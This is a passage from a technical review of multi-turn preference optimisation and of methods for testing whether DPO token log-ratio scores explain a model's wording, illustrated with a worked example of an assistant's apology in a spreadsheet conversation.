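In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained models to negotiate and cooperate with other language models in role-played social scenes. They object that one whole conversation may be rated above another because the other speaker behaved differently, which makes it hard for the model to learn what it did right. They also criticise DMPO for normalising by length without proof and for counting the discount twice. The second criticism is open to dispute, because the discount inside the occupancy measure cancels out of the ratio and only the one in the preference formula affects the weights.

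Ma and colleagues have GPT-4o find a turn in a bad conversation where the model went wrong. They sample five continuations from just before that turn, keep the best one, and cut matching segments of equal length from it and from the original. The loss sums the log ratios over the segments, weighting every turn equally, as in multi-turn DPO. They argue that the constant Z cancels exactly because both segments start from the same history and have the same number of turns. But substituting the occupancy measure as they define it gives earlier turns more weight than later ones, as in DMPO, so equal lengths alone don't explain the equal weights.

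Starting late gives the other speaker less influence on the outcome. Choosing the best of five continuations increases that influence, because it favours those in which the other speaker happened to be cooperative. If a clarifying question gets a helpful reply half the time and the model asks it in all five continuations, the chance of at least one helpful reply is 97 percent.

When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked to a copy of itself, the average rating for reaching the goal, on a scale of 0 to 10, was 7.95 after ordinary DPO and 8.56 after SDPO. DMPO reached 8.28, and ordinary DPO applied to whole conversations reached 8.29 with the same data. In this test, training on more than one turn raised the rating, but DMPO's weights and normalisation did not.

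### MTPO: comparing finished conversations

Lang and colleagues drop the Bradley-Terry reward. In their method, MTPO, a preference model reads two finished conversations and estimates the probability that the first is better. The value of a turn y after a history h is then

$$
Q(h, y) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,P(\text{finished conversation} \succ \pi') - \alpha \sum \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\Big|\; h, y\,\Big]
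$$

P is the probability that the finished conversation beats one produced by a comparison model π′. The sum covers the penalties for departing from the reference model from this turn on, and α plays the role of β. The average is over everything that can still happen, including the user's replies. This handles those replies correctly, because the value of a question the model asks includes both helpful and unhelpful replies, weighted by how likely they are. However, training needs a real or simulated user who responds to the model's new behaviour, and a second network to estimate the values.

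The comparison model always starts at the beginning of the conversation, even when Q describes turn 9. Lang and colleagues admit that this may look peculiar. At every turn, the preference part of Q is therefore the chance of ending up with a better conversation than a fresh attempt would produce. A history from which every continuation is poor gets a low value, even if the assistant chooses the best one available.

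The log ratio doesn't inherit this common scale. MTPO improves the model step by step against itself, and at the end point, where a further step changes nothing, its update rule gives

$$
\alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)} = Q(h, y) - \alpha \log \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid h)\, e^{\,Q(h, y')/\alpha}
$$

The last term is again a value that depends on the history, so the turn score of an MTPO model is still an advantage with its own zero at each turn. Putting scores from different turns on one scale requires the value network.

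In the main test, a model with 3 billion parameters taught a topic to a student played by another language model. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, reinforcement learning on whole conversations beat reinforcement learning on single turns 82 percent of the time, and the best version of MTPO beat that whole-conversation method 86 percent of the time. With a different judge, the same version of MTPO beat another model trained on single turns 63 percent of the time. That model's labels came from playing both conversations to the end. Lang and colleagues suggest that the gap is partly due to comparing only replies to the same history. They also point out that such labels go out of date as the model changes during training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

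*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also treats the randomness of user responses as an obstacle, and it assigns rewards to turns instead of tokens. None of these methods deals with the shared history. They all compare the tuned model with a reference model that is given the same transcript, so any influence of the tuned model's earlier replies on the reference model affects the log ratios, as in ordinary DPO.

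## How reliable are the scores in multi-turn conversations when they are tested?

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* provides the most direct test of log-ratio scores in conversations. The researchers trained a model so that the sum of its log ratios over a conversation predicts how well the conversation turned out. These sums ranked whole conversations fairly well, and the turn scores often matched experts' choices of the best and worst turns, but the scores of single words kept changing during training. The results only partly apply to a chat model tuned with DPO, because all the conversations were short and the model learned from their outcomes instead of from preferences between replies.

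### Training the log ratios to predict an outcome

The method, ITPO, needs an assistant, a simulated user, a scoring model and a fixed reference model. In the main experiments, the assistant and the scoring model both start as copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct plays the user. A conversation's total score S is the sum of its turn scores, with the scoring model taking the place of the tuned model. The loss for one conversation is

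$$
\mathcal{L} = -R \log \sigma(S) - (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(S)\big)
$$

where R is the outcome, from 0 to 1. The loss is lowest when σ(S) equals R, so a total of zero predicts an outcome of 0.5. One document-writing conversation had an outcome of 0.09, which calls for a total of −2.31. With β at 0.005 in that task, the log ratios would have to add up to about −460. Unlike a DPO reply score, this total is a prediction in its own right.

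The tests covered three tasks with 500 or 550 cases each. In mathematics tutoring, the user reveals a problem piece by piece, and the outcome is 1 if the assistant's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In document writing, the user knows the summary of an existing article, and the outcome measures how closely the wording of the assistant's draft matches that article. In medical recommendation, the user plays a patient, and a language model grades the diagnosis and the advice. Conversations last at most five turns in the first two tasks and six in the third.

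### Ranking whole conversations

The assistant held eight conversations from each opening request, and the researchers ranked these conversations by total score and by outcome. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau settled between 0.5 and 0.75. If there are no ties, 75 to 87.5 percent of the pairs of conversations are in the same order in both rankings.

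This figure may somewhat overstate the scores' reliability. The researchers measured it on batches sampled during training, and the scoring model is trained on each batch before it assigns the rewards, so some of the agreement may come from conversations whose outcomes the model had just learned. The figure also doesn't measure reliability for single turns or words. PRIME, a rival method that uses the token scores separately, reached the same range.

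### Stable turns and unstable words

The researchers rescored a fixed set of 400 conversations throughout training. They compared the rankings of turns and tokens at each step with their rankings by average score over the last 70 steps. The turn rankings came close to these final rankings early on, while the token rankings took much longer. In one mathematics conversation, the first turn had the highest score from step 20 onward, but the scores of words such as "with" and "please" rose and fell between training steps.

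Turn rankings from Norm-ITPO, a variant of ITPO, correlated strongly with ITPO's, even though the two runs learned from different sampled conversations. This is the closest the research comes to comparing scores across separate training runs. But both scoring models started from the same weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether different starting weights would change the rankings.

Turn length alone can also make rankings stable. If every token scores about −0.002, a turn of 300 tokens totals −0.6 and a turn of 100 tokens totals −0.2. The conversations in the fixed set never change, so the longer turn would rank lower at every step and in both runs. Repeating the analysis with the average score per token would show how much of the stability remains.

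The scale of the scores was less stable than their ranking. The researchers fitted a straight line relating total scores to outcomes for each group of eight document-writing conversations. The slope changed during training even though the conversations stayed the same. A difference of 0.5 between two total scores can therefore correspond to a large difference in outcome at one checkpoint and a small one at another.

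Norm-ITPO deals with this by using the turn scores only to divide up the known outcome:

$$
w_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\eta}}, \qquad \text{reward for turn } k = w_k R
$$

Here S_k is the score of turn k, and η is 0.4. If a conversation has an outcome of 0.8 and turn scores of 0.4, 0 and 0, the turns receive rewards of 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17. If the scores double to 0.8, 0 and 0, the rewards become 0.63, 0.085 and 0.085. The rewards always add up to the outcome, but the split between turns still depends on the scale of the scores. The rewards are also never negative, so even a turn that damaged the conversation receives some credit.

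### Why adding up the scores helps

Adding up token scores reduces noise relative to the total score because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the true score of each token in a turn is 0.01, and training noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a single token, the noise is five times as large as the score. Over 100 tokens, the true scores add up to 1.0, while the standard deviation of the summed errors grows only to 0.5.

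This depends on the errors being nearly independent. If the errors of any two tokens in the turn had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum would be 1.65, larger than the true total. *Se-DPO* found almost no correlation between neighbouring fluctuations, which is encouraging, but its measurements came from single replies.

In theory, a word's score can also change between checkpoints without changing the total, because the values in the middle of a turn cancel in the sum. Suppose the value is 0.2 before "please", 0.5 after it and 0.6 after the next word. If neither word has a reward of its own, each scores the change in value, which is 0.3 for "please" and 0.1 for the next word. If a later checkpoint puts the value after "please" at 0.1, the scores become −0.1 and 0.5, but they still add up to 0.4. Some of the swings on such words may come from credit moving between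 neighbours.

Adding up the word scores in a turn hides which words contributed to the total. If a useful explanation scores 0.4 and a false claim scores −0.4, they add up to zero, the same total as for a turn that training didn't affect. Long turns can get large totals from many tiny scores, and a single extreme token can outweigh all the others. Adding up scores over phrases or sentences is a reasonable compromise for explaining the wording of a reply, though shorter spans leave more noise.

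### What the experts marked

The researchers also drew 32 conversations at random from the fixed set and had three experts independently mark the best and worst turn in each, then resolve their disagreements. The table shows how many of the 64 labels each method matched.

| Method | Matching labels | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 58 | 90.6 |
| Norm-ITPO | 48 | 75.0 |
| ITPO | 47 | 73.4 |
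| Random choice | 16 | 25.0 |

If the labels were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for ITPO's result would run from about 62 to 83 percent. But the labels come in pairs from the same conversation, so the true uncertainty could be larger. If both labels in a conversation were always right or wrong together, the interval would run from 56 to 86 percent. Even then, the scores clearly do better than chance. Gemini probably does better than ITPO. The two versions of ITPO differ by one label, which doesn't show that either is better. The sample is too small to show whether the scores work equally well in different tasks or at different points in a conversation.

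Random choice is also an easy method to beat. The four example conversations printed in full all start with the same request, for an article about a partnership between two blockchain projects. In three of them, the experts marked the first turn as the worst. The simulated user is told to make vague or incomplete requests at first, so the first draft lacks details that the user mentions only later. A rule that always picked the first turn as the worst might match many of the labels in this task, so the scores should have to beat that rule too.

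The experts also judged the quality of each response, whereas the score should measure its advantage, which is how much better the response is than expected at that point in the conversation. A first draft can be the weakest response in the conversation and still be the best anyone could write with the information available, so its score shouldn't be low. Some scores that disagree with the experts may therefore be correct, and some that agree may be wrong.

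### Comparing turn scores with random credit

Training results provide another check on the scores. Norm-ITPO divides each conversation's outcome among its turns according to the turn scores, while a control divides it at random. The table shows the task results on a scale from 0 to 100 for two reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, which both evaluate a conversation against others from the same opening request.

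| Source of the rewards | Maths, RLOO | Maths, GRPO | Writing, RLOO | Writing, GRPO | Medical, RLOO | Medical, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 30.00 | 26.62 | 37.81 | 38.47 | 63.15 | 61.95 |
| Shares chosen by a language model | 28.87 | 30.62 | 42.34 | 42.47 | 66.77 | 63.12 |
| Token scores (PRIME) | 29.75 | 30.19 | 40.95 | 39.54 | 61.42 | 56.36 |
| Turn scores (ITPO) | 29.06 | 26.37 | 44.59 | 44.60 | 68.43 | 67.61 |
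| Normalised turn scores (Norm-ITPO) | 32.50 | 31.12 | 44.83 | 42.78 | 69.24 | 71.74 |

Norm-ITPO beats random shares of the reward in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 9.8 points. This is better evidence that credit is well placed than the comparison with random weights in *TIS-DPO*, because here both methods distribute the same total reward. Some of the lead could still come from a turn's position, for example if the last turn usually matters most. Comparing Norm-ITPO with a fixed split of the reward by turn number would test this.

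Comparing ITPO with PRIME shows the effect of adding up token scores within a turn. Training with turn scores does better by 3.6 to 11.3 points in writing and medicine, but worse by 0.7 and 3.8 points in mathematics. Adding up the scores therefore doesn't always improve training, even though the turn rankings stabilize sooner.

### What carries over to a DPO-tuned chat model

The argument for summing scores within a turn applies equally to DPO token scores, which also change during training. When a turn's total conflicts with the colour of a single word, the total is usually safer to trust.

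The 73 percent agreement with experts doesn't apply to scores from ordinary DPO. ITPO's scoring model is trained on how conversations end, so it can learn that a clarifying question in turn 1 leads to a better answer in turn 4. Ordinary DPO learns only from single replies, and its scores from different turns don't share a zero point.

ITPO also uses a separate model to score the conversation the assistant writes, whereas a DPO chat model usually scores its own text, which pushes the average score above zero. ITPO's scoring model trained for 20 passes on a few hundred cases of one narrow task, while a general chat model has to cover every subject its users bring up.

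In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on pairs of whole interactions with the DPO loss, and scored each step by the log ratio for its text. On a simulated shopping task, an agent trained with these step scores succeeded 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent using PRIME's token scores and 77.4 percent using RLOO with the final outcome alone. The standard deviations over three random seeds were between 1.1 and 2.8 points, so the lead over token scores is only moderately certain.

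Liu and colleagues use the agent's previous version as the reference model and replace it as training proceeds, so a high score marks a step that the latest comparisons favoured. The ratio between a finished chat model and its SFT model reflects all of preference training, so it could rank the same steps differently.

### Measurements by turn number

None of these experiments shows how log ratios change as a conversation gets longer. The most useful measurements of this come from distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the student on simulated household tasks and multi-step web searches. At every turn, they measured its KL divergence from the teacher, which is the average log ratio between the two models.

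The divergence was highest in the first few turns. The last third of the turns contributed only 3.6 to 4.5 percent of the total in the household tasks and 11 to 13 percent in the searches, partly because fewer runs lasted that long. In the household tasks, failed runs mostly had a lower divergence than successful ones, especially in later turns. Zhou and colleagues explain that failed runs often fall into loops, where both models can easily predict the next repetition. If the same happens in chats, a late turn with almost no colour could mean that the conversation is stuck in a loop.

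They describe this with a simple model. In a given context, both models assign a share λ of their probability to the same "forced" continuations, such as repeated strings or fixed formatting. They divide the remaining 1 − λ according to their own "free" distributions. Then

$$
\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) \;\le\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S^{\text{free}} \,\|\, p_T^{\text{free}})
$$

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. Suppose that, when nothing is forced, the student chooses word A 80 percent of the time and word B 20 percent, while the teacher does the opposite. The divergence is 0.83. If a third word now takes 90 percent of the probability in both models, the divergence drops to 0.083, although the models disagree about A and B as much as before.

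The formula limits only the average score. When the student writes A, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02, and the log ratio is still log 4, or 1.39. The average score of late turns could therefore fall while a few words that involve a real choice keep strong colours. This is a reason to look at single tokens in late turns, even though their scores are noisy.

The evidence is limited because the teacher is a larger model, not the one the student started from, and the student is learning to match it throughout the measurements. Nobody measured λ directly either. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the fall over successive turns could partly reflect real agreement between the models.

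Dongre and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4.1 showed no such decline. They argue that divergence is pulled back towards a stable level, because it tends to drop after turns where it is high. Without reminders of the goal, their fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.43. But numbers that vary independently around a fixed average also give a slope of −1, because the value after an unusually high one is, on average, back at the mean. Their data are therefore compatible with no trend at all. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, which suggests that late scores can depend on what the user has recently said.

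Other researchers have studied how a model's behaviour changes in long chats, using measures other than the log ratio. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by K. Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked internal activations and found that three models moved away from their usual assistant persona in conversations about therapy or the philosophy of AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in 23 models after long coding sessions, comparing each model with its own behaviour after filler text. If preference training produced the persona, a model that loses it might move closer to its reference model, which would shrink its log ratios, or it might move in some new direction, which might make them grow. None of these measurements can distinguish the two cases.

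There seem to be no published measurements of DPO token scores over long conversations, or even of their average by turn number. Both would be easy to compute from existing checkpoints, but the average could fall in later turns either because training influences late replies less or because of the shared history.

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) uses a comparison that could help separate these causes. Its training method gives the model a conversation in which the user reveals a request in pieces, and gives the frozen original model the whole request in one prompt. With h for the conversation, c for the single prompt and y for the reply, the log ratio splits exactly into two parts:

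$$
\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid h)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)}
$$

The first part is the usual log ratio, and the second measures how much the history changed the reference model's prediction. The method makes this comparison only after the user's final message, because until then the single prompt contains information the assistant hasn't received.

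In the earlier example of an assistant that keeps offering further help, the tuned model gave the first word of the offer in turn 6 a probability of 0.90, and the reference model gave it 0.70. Suppose the reference model gives that word a probability of 0.05 when its input is only a single prompt. The full log ratio is then 2.89, of which 0.25 is the usual score before multiplication by β and 2.64 comes from the history. The tuned model wrote the earlier offers in that history, so part of the 2.64 is an indirect effect of preference training that the usual score for turn 6 leaves out.

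## How can one check that a token score explains what a model said?

A token score explains how preference training changed the probability of a word at a given point in a text, but not why the word was probable there to begin with. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for language models in general. Most methods explain why a single model produced an output, while explaining a change requires comparing the model before and after further training.

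The comma in the kidney-bean reply was likely even though training hadn't raised its probability, while a rare token can get a high score and still be unlikely. The score doesn't show which part of the conversation led to either token, or which computation inside the network produced it.

A high score for "sorry" does not by itself show that the model apologised because people prefer apologies. That explanation also assumes that training promoted apologising and not just the word "sorry", that this happened in the preference stage, and that labellers favoured apologies. Each assumption needs a separate check because any of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

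### An apology in turn 7

Suppose an assistant is helping a user build a household budget in a spreadsheet and has apologised once, in turn 4, for a faulty formula. The user then writes "The total is still wrong", and the assistant begins turn 7 with "Sorry about that. The range should end at row 40." The reference model, here the SFT model, gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.20 as the opening word, and the tuned model gives it 0.50. The log ratio is 0.92, so with β at 0.1 the token score is 0.092. All the numbers about this conversation are invented.

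The explanation to test is that preference training made the assistant more likely to apologise when a user reports a mistake, because labellers preferred replies that apologised.

### Other ways to apologise

The implicit reward often doesn't carry over to paraphrases, so it makes sense to check first whether a score depends on the exact wording. The table compares "Sorry" with two other apologetic openings. The probability of an opening with several tokens is the product of its token probabilities.

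| Opening of turn 7 | Reference model | Tuned model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| I apologize | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.51 |
| My mistake | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Any of these apologies | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| No apology | 0.65 | 0.40 | −0.49 |

The log ratio for "Sorry" splits exactly into two parts:

$$
\log\frac{0.50}{0.20} = \log\frac{0.60}{0.35} + \log\frac{0.50/0.60}{0.20/0.35}, \qquad 0.92 = 0.54 + 0.38
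$$

The 0.54 measures how much training promoted apologising at this point, and the 0.38 measures how much it favoured "Sorry" over other apologies. If the probability of any apology had stayed at 0.35, the first part would be zero. Training would only have shifted probability from other apologies to "Sorry", and the explanation would fail even if "Sorry" had the same strong colour.

The result depends on which openings count as apologies, so one should decide this before looking at the probabilities. It may be easier to sample openings from both models and have someone who doesn't know which model produced each one count the apologies. A hundred samples from each model would be enough to detect a difference as large as 35 percent versus 60 percent.

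### Another reference model and another training run

If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of only 0.02, SFT raised the word's log-probability by 2.30, far more than the 0.92 that preference training added. The explanation still holds because it concerns only the 0.92, but it would fail if that increase were close to zero.

Repeating the preference training with other random seeds shows how much the log ratio of 0.92 depends on chance. If five runs give log ratios of 0.60, 0.75, 0.88, 0.92 and 1.10, their mean is 0.85 and their standard deviation is 0.19, so the direction of the effect looks dependable. If two of the five values were negative, the colour would be weak evidence about the preferences in the data.

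Even a stable score could come from preference training in general rather than from apologies in the data. Ciaperoni and colleagues control for this with a placebo, a second model trained in the same way on data without the suspected cause. In their main example, they fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice and the placebo on correct medical advice. They gave both models 93 descriptions of urgent cases. Training on harmful advice made the model recommend urgent care less often, by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The placebo's rate didn't change significantly.

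To test whether labellers' choices between replies with and without an apology raised the score of "Sorry", one could repeat the DPO run without the pairs in which only one reply apologises. A second run would drop the same number of pairs at random, to control for the smaller dataset. If "Sorry" gained about 0.9 in both runs, those choices would not explain the gain. It might come from a preference for informal language, for example.

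### Changing an earlier turn

The next check concerns the conversation. One replaces an earlier message, keeps the rest of the text fixed, and runs both models again.

| Conversation before turn 7 | Reference model | Tuned model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| "Can you add a chart?" instead of the complaint | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| No apology in turn 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.20 |

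Without the complaint, "Sorry" is 50 times less probable under both models. The complaint is clearly a main reason why the assistant apologised, yet removing it leaves the score unchanged. With h for the original conversation, h′ for the altered one and w for the word, the change in the log ratio is

$$
\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid h')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid h')} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(w\mid h')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid h')}
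$$

The right side is the message's effect on the tuned model minus its effect on the reference model. The message therefore changes the score only if training changed how strongly the model responds to it. To find out which messages led the tuned model to produce the word, one has to look at that model's probabilities alone.

The unchanged score is evidence against part of the explanation. Training multiplied the probability of "Sorry" by 2.5 whether or not the user had complained, so on the log scale it didn't teach the assistant to respond to complaints in particular. But it added 30 percentage points after a complaint and only 0.6 after the request for a chart, so nearly all the extra apologies would still follow complaints. A report on such a check should give the probabilities as well as the ratio.

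Removing the apology from turn 4 raises the log ratio from 0.92 to 2.20. Without it, the tuned model is almost as likely to apologize in turn 7, but the reference model is much less likely to, so the earlier apology had hidden much of training's effect on that turn. Deleting a message can also make a conversation incoherent, which may change both models' probabilities. It is safer to try several neutral replacements of similar length and check whether they give similar results.

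### Asking a reward model and human readers

To test whether people prefer the apology, one needs a version of the reply without it: "The range should end at row 40." Both versions answer the same history, so their reply scores are comparable. Suppose the version with the apology scores 0.30 and the other scores 0.10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 0.20 means a 55 percent chance that the version with the apology is preferred.

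Detecting a difference this small requires many judgements. With 1,000 comparisons from similar conversations, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If readers chose the apology only 46 percent of the time, the result would contradict the score. Training would still have promoted "Sorry", but not because people like these readers preferred it.

An explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs can help explain why the token score favours an apology that readers don't. If the reward model also gives a higher reward to the reply with the apology, the labellers probably preferred it too, and the readers' preferences differ from theirs. If it gives a higher reward to the reply without the apology, the token score may be a by-product of DPO. Because the reward model can make mistakes, this comparison is weaker evidence than a count of how often labellers chose the apologetic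 reply in the training data.

Readers should compare complete replies instead of marking single words as good or bad, because a word's score also reflects what the word leads to.

### Scaling the log ratio up and down

The checks so far score texts that already exist. One can also generate new text while making the effect of preference training stronger or weaker, and count how often the assistant apologises. For a token v after the text s, the adjusted probability is

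$$
\pi_\lambda(v \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(s)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)}\right)^{\lambda}
$$

where Z_λ(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. Values above 1 exaggerate what training changed.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived this formula from the KL-regularised objective in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. If the model is perfectly trained and the formula is applied to whole replies, the result is exactly the model that training with β/λ instead of β would have produced. Applying the formula token by token is an approximation, because the value of a partial reply also depends on β. In the earlier "I'm sorry" example, the tuned model begins with "I'm" 81 percent of the time when β is 1. Training with β at 0.5 would raise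 this to 96.5 percent, while the token formula with λ at 2 gives 94.6 percent.

If each opening in the first table counts as a single option, the formula gives these probabilities for turn 7:

| λ | "Sorry" | Any of the three apologies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

These increases are not evidence for the explanation, because raising λ always makes a word more probable if its log ratio is above the average at that position. A more informative test is to let the adjusted model write complete replies and conversations. For instance, the reference model might apologise as often as the tuned model, but in its second sentence. Raising λ would then move the apology to the start of the reply without making apologies more frequent, and the opening word's high score would be misleading.

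If the explanation is right, the rate of apologies per complaint should rise with λ, but the total number of apologies can still fall. Suppose the assistant apologises after 35 percent of complaints when λ is 0 and after 60 percent when λ is 1. If preference training also improved its formulas, users might complain 40 times per hundred conversations in the first case and 20 times in the second. Total apologies would then fall from 14 to 12 per hundred conversations, although the assistant had become more likely to apologise after a complaint.

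Liu and colleagues show such a change of behaviour in Zephyr-7B, a model tuned with DPO, by asking it how to make a fake credit card. With λ at 0, the reply listed the steps. At 1/6, the reply expressed disapproval but offered a general overview, and at 1 it advised strongly against the plan. At 10, the words began to run together. Large values of λ can therefore produce garbled text, where counting words is of little use.

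They also compared scaling with retraining, on summaries of Reddit posts. For λ from 0.5 to 10, the scaled model's win rates were generally close to those of models trained with the corresponding β, which supports using λ as a substitute for retraining. But the summarisers were trained by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, and similar win rates don't guarantee similar word frequencies.

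### Adding the log ratio to another model

One can also add a small model's log ratio to a larger model, as Mitchell and colleagues did. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call this proxy tuning and write it in terms of logits:

$$
\text{logits} = s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}})
$$

The factor α plays the same role as λ. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, in the theory of token scores, the added difference represents the small model's advantage. If an apology becomes more frequent even when a different model writes the text, the log ratio contains a transferable habit, and the result is less likely to depend on one particular network.

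With α at 1, Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models to steer the larger base models. On average across five measures, this closed 91 percent of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter base model and its chat version, and 88 percent of the gap for the 70-billion-parameter model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a version that combines predictions byte by byte. Llama 3.1 8B, steered this way by a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, outperformed both its unsteered base version and the small tuned model.

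Liu and colleagues also looked at which words gained most when they steered the 13-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, a set of often misleading questions. The top ten included "Here", "Additionally", "While" and "common", as in "is a common myth". In solutions to arithmetic problems, the probability of the chosen tokens rose by an average of 0.131 to the left of the equals sign and 0.056 to the right. The researchers conclude that tuning contributes more to reasoning than to facts. But the left side nearly fixes the result, so the probability of the right answer may already have been high in the base model, with little room to rise.

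Raising α from 0.2 to 2.0 also changed whole answers. The share of truthful answers kept rising, while the share of informative ones peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often. The apology test checks for this kind of graded response. However, isolating the effect of preferences would require replacing the small, untuned base model in the formula with an SFT model.

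### Which words in the prompt gained influence?

Replacing messages one at a time is slow in a long conversation. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each word in the prompt contributed to an output. Ciaperoni and colleagues applied one such method, Integrated Gradients, to their medical model with a prompt about a headache. "Headache" had the highest attribution in the fine-tuned model, but after they subtracted the original model's attributions, "mild" ranked first across three training seeds. This fits a model that has learned to play down symptoms, a change that the fine-tuned model's attributions alone would not have revealed.

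A token score is assigned to a word in the reply, so it can't identify which earlier words influenced that word. For the apology, one could compute attributions for "Sorry" in both models and see whether "still wrong" has more influence in the tuned model than in the reference model. Ciaperoni and colleagues caution that such differences are mainly correlational, so replacing the message is still the better test of a cause.

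Their description suggests they computed each model's attributions for its own reply. If so, part of the difference could reflect what the two models wrote instead of how they read the prompt. Token scores avoid this problem because both models score the same reply, and the scores cover every word in it at once. The medical example also concerns training on harmful advice, so it doesn't show which prompt words gain influence in preference tuning.

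Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten standards for explaining a change between two models. Token scores meet the standard of a common measurement by design, and the checks on seeds, placebos and scaled text cover several others. Scoring "Sorry" at checkpoints saved during training can meet another standard, which is to find when a change began. Token scores can't locate the change in particular parts of the network, which is also one of the standards.

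### Comparing the inside of the two models

Some methods compare activations, the numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models, each trained on something specific, such as false facts about baking. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the texts. They translated these averages into related words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the texts were unrelated to finance.

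Adding the difference back into the model during generation also pushed its replies towards the subject of its training. A model trained to express a love of cats answered a request for a barista joke with a "cozy cat coffee". An agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well with this information as when it could only chat with the models.

Token scores have no equivalent of this second step, in which the researchers change an internal state and watch the effect. But an average over unrelated texts can't explain why the assistant said "Sorry" in turn 7. Diff Mining did better in Kocher and colleagues' tests even at listing the subjects a model has learned. The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. The researchers also warn that such narrowly trained models may not be representative of chat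 training.

Layer patching tests where in the network a change takes effect. Researchers run both models on the same text, copy a single layer's activations from one model into the other, and measure how the output changes. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into its base model and measured how much this raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers.

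This is weak evidence about preference tuning. Chaudhury used 80 preference pairs and one pair of models, and describes the tuned model both as preference-tuned and as the product of supervised fine-tuning. A regression singled out layer 8, but its coefficient was negative, so larger differences between the models' activations in that layer went with smaller gains. The measure also sums log-probabilities over whole replies. If a patch lowered every token's log-probability by 0.5, a reply 100 tokens shorter than its rival would gain 50 relative to it from length alone. Differences in length could therefore explain part of the mean effect of about 160 that Chaudhury reports for layer 9.

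Ciaperoni and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence from patching, again for harmful medical advice. Copying the original model's activations into the third-to-last layer raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.2 to 20.4). Doing the same in an early layer produced no significant recovery.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, applied a similar test to DPO. Their Llama 3 8B model answered questions in which a supplied text contradicted what it had learned in pretraining, and the preferred answer followed the text. They switched off the attention part of one layer at a time and measured how this changed the model's preference for that answer. DPO reversed the direction of the average effect in 8 of the 32 layers. After DPO, 11 layers still reduced the preference for that answer, 8 of them by a statistically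 clear amount.

The log ratio of 0.92 for "Sorry" could likewise come from layers that support the apology more strongly or from layers that oppose it less. Both would produce the same output probabilities, so token scores can't distinguish them. Switching off layers could distinguish them, but each layer requires another run over the text, and someone has to choose a word to examine and an alternative to compare it with. Token scores can help with that choice, because one run of each model is enough to find the few words in a long conversation whose probabilities changed most.
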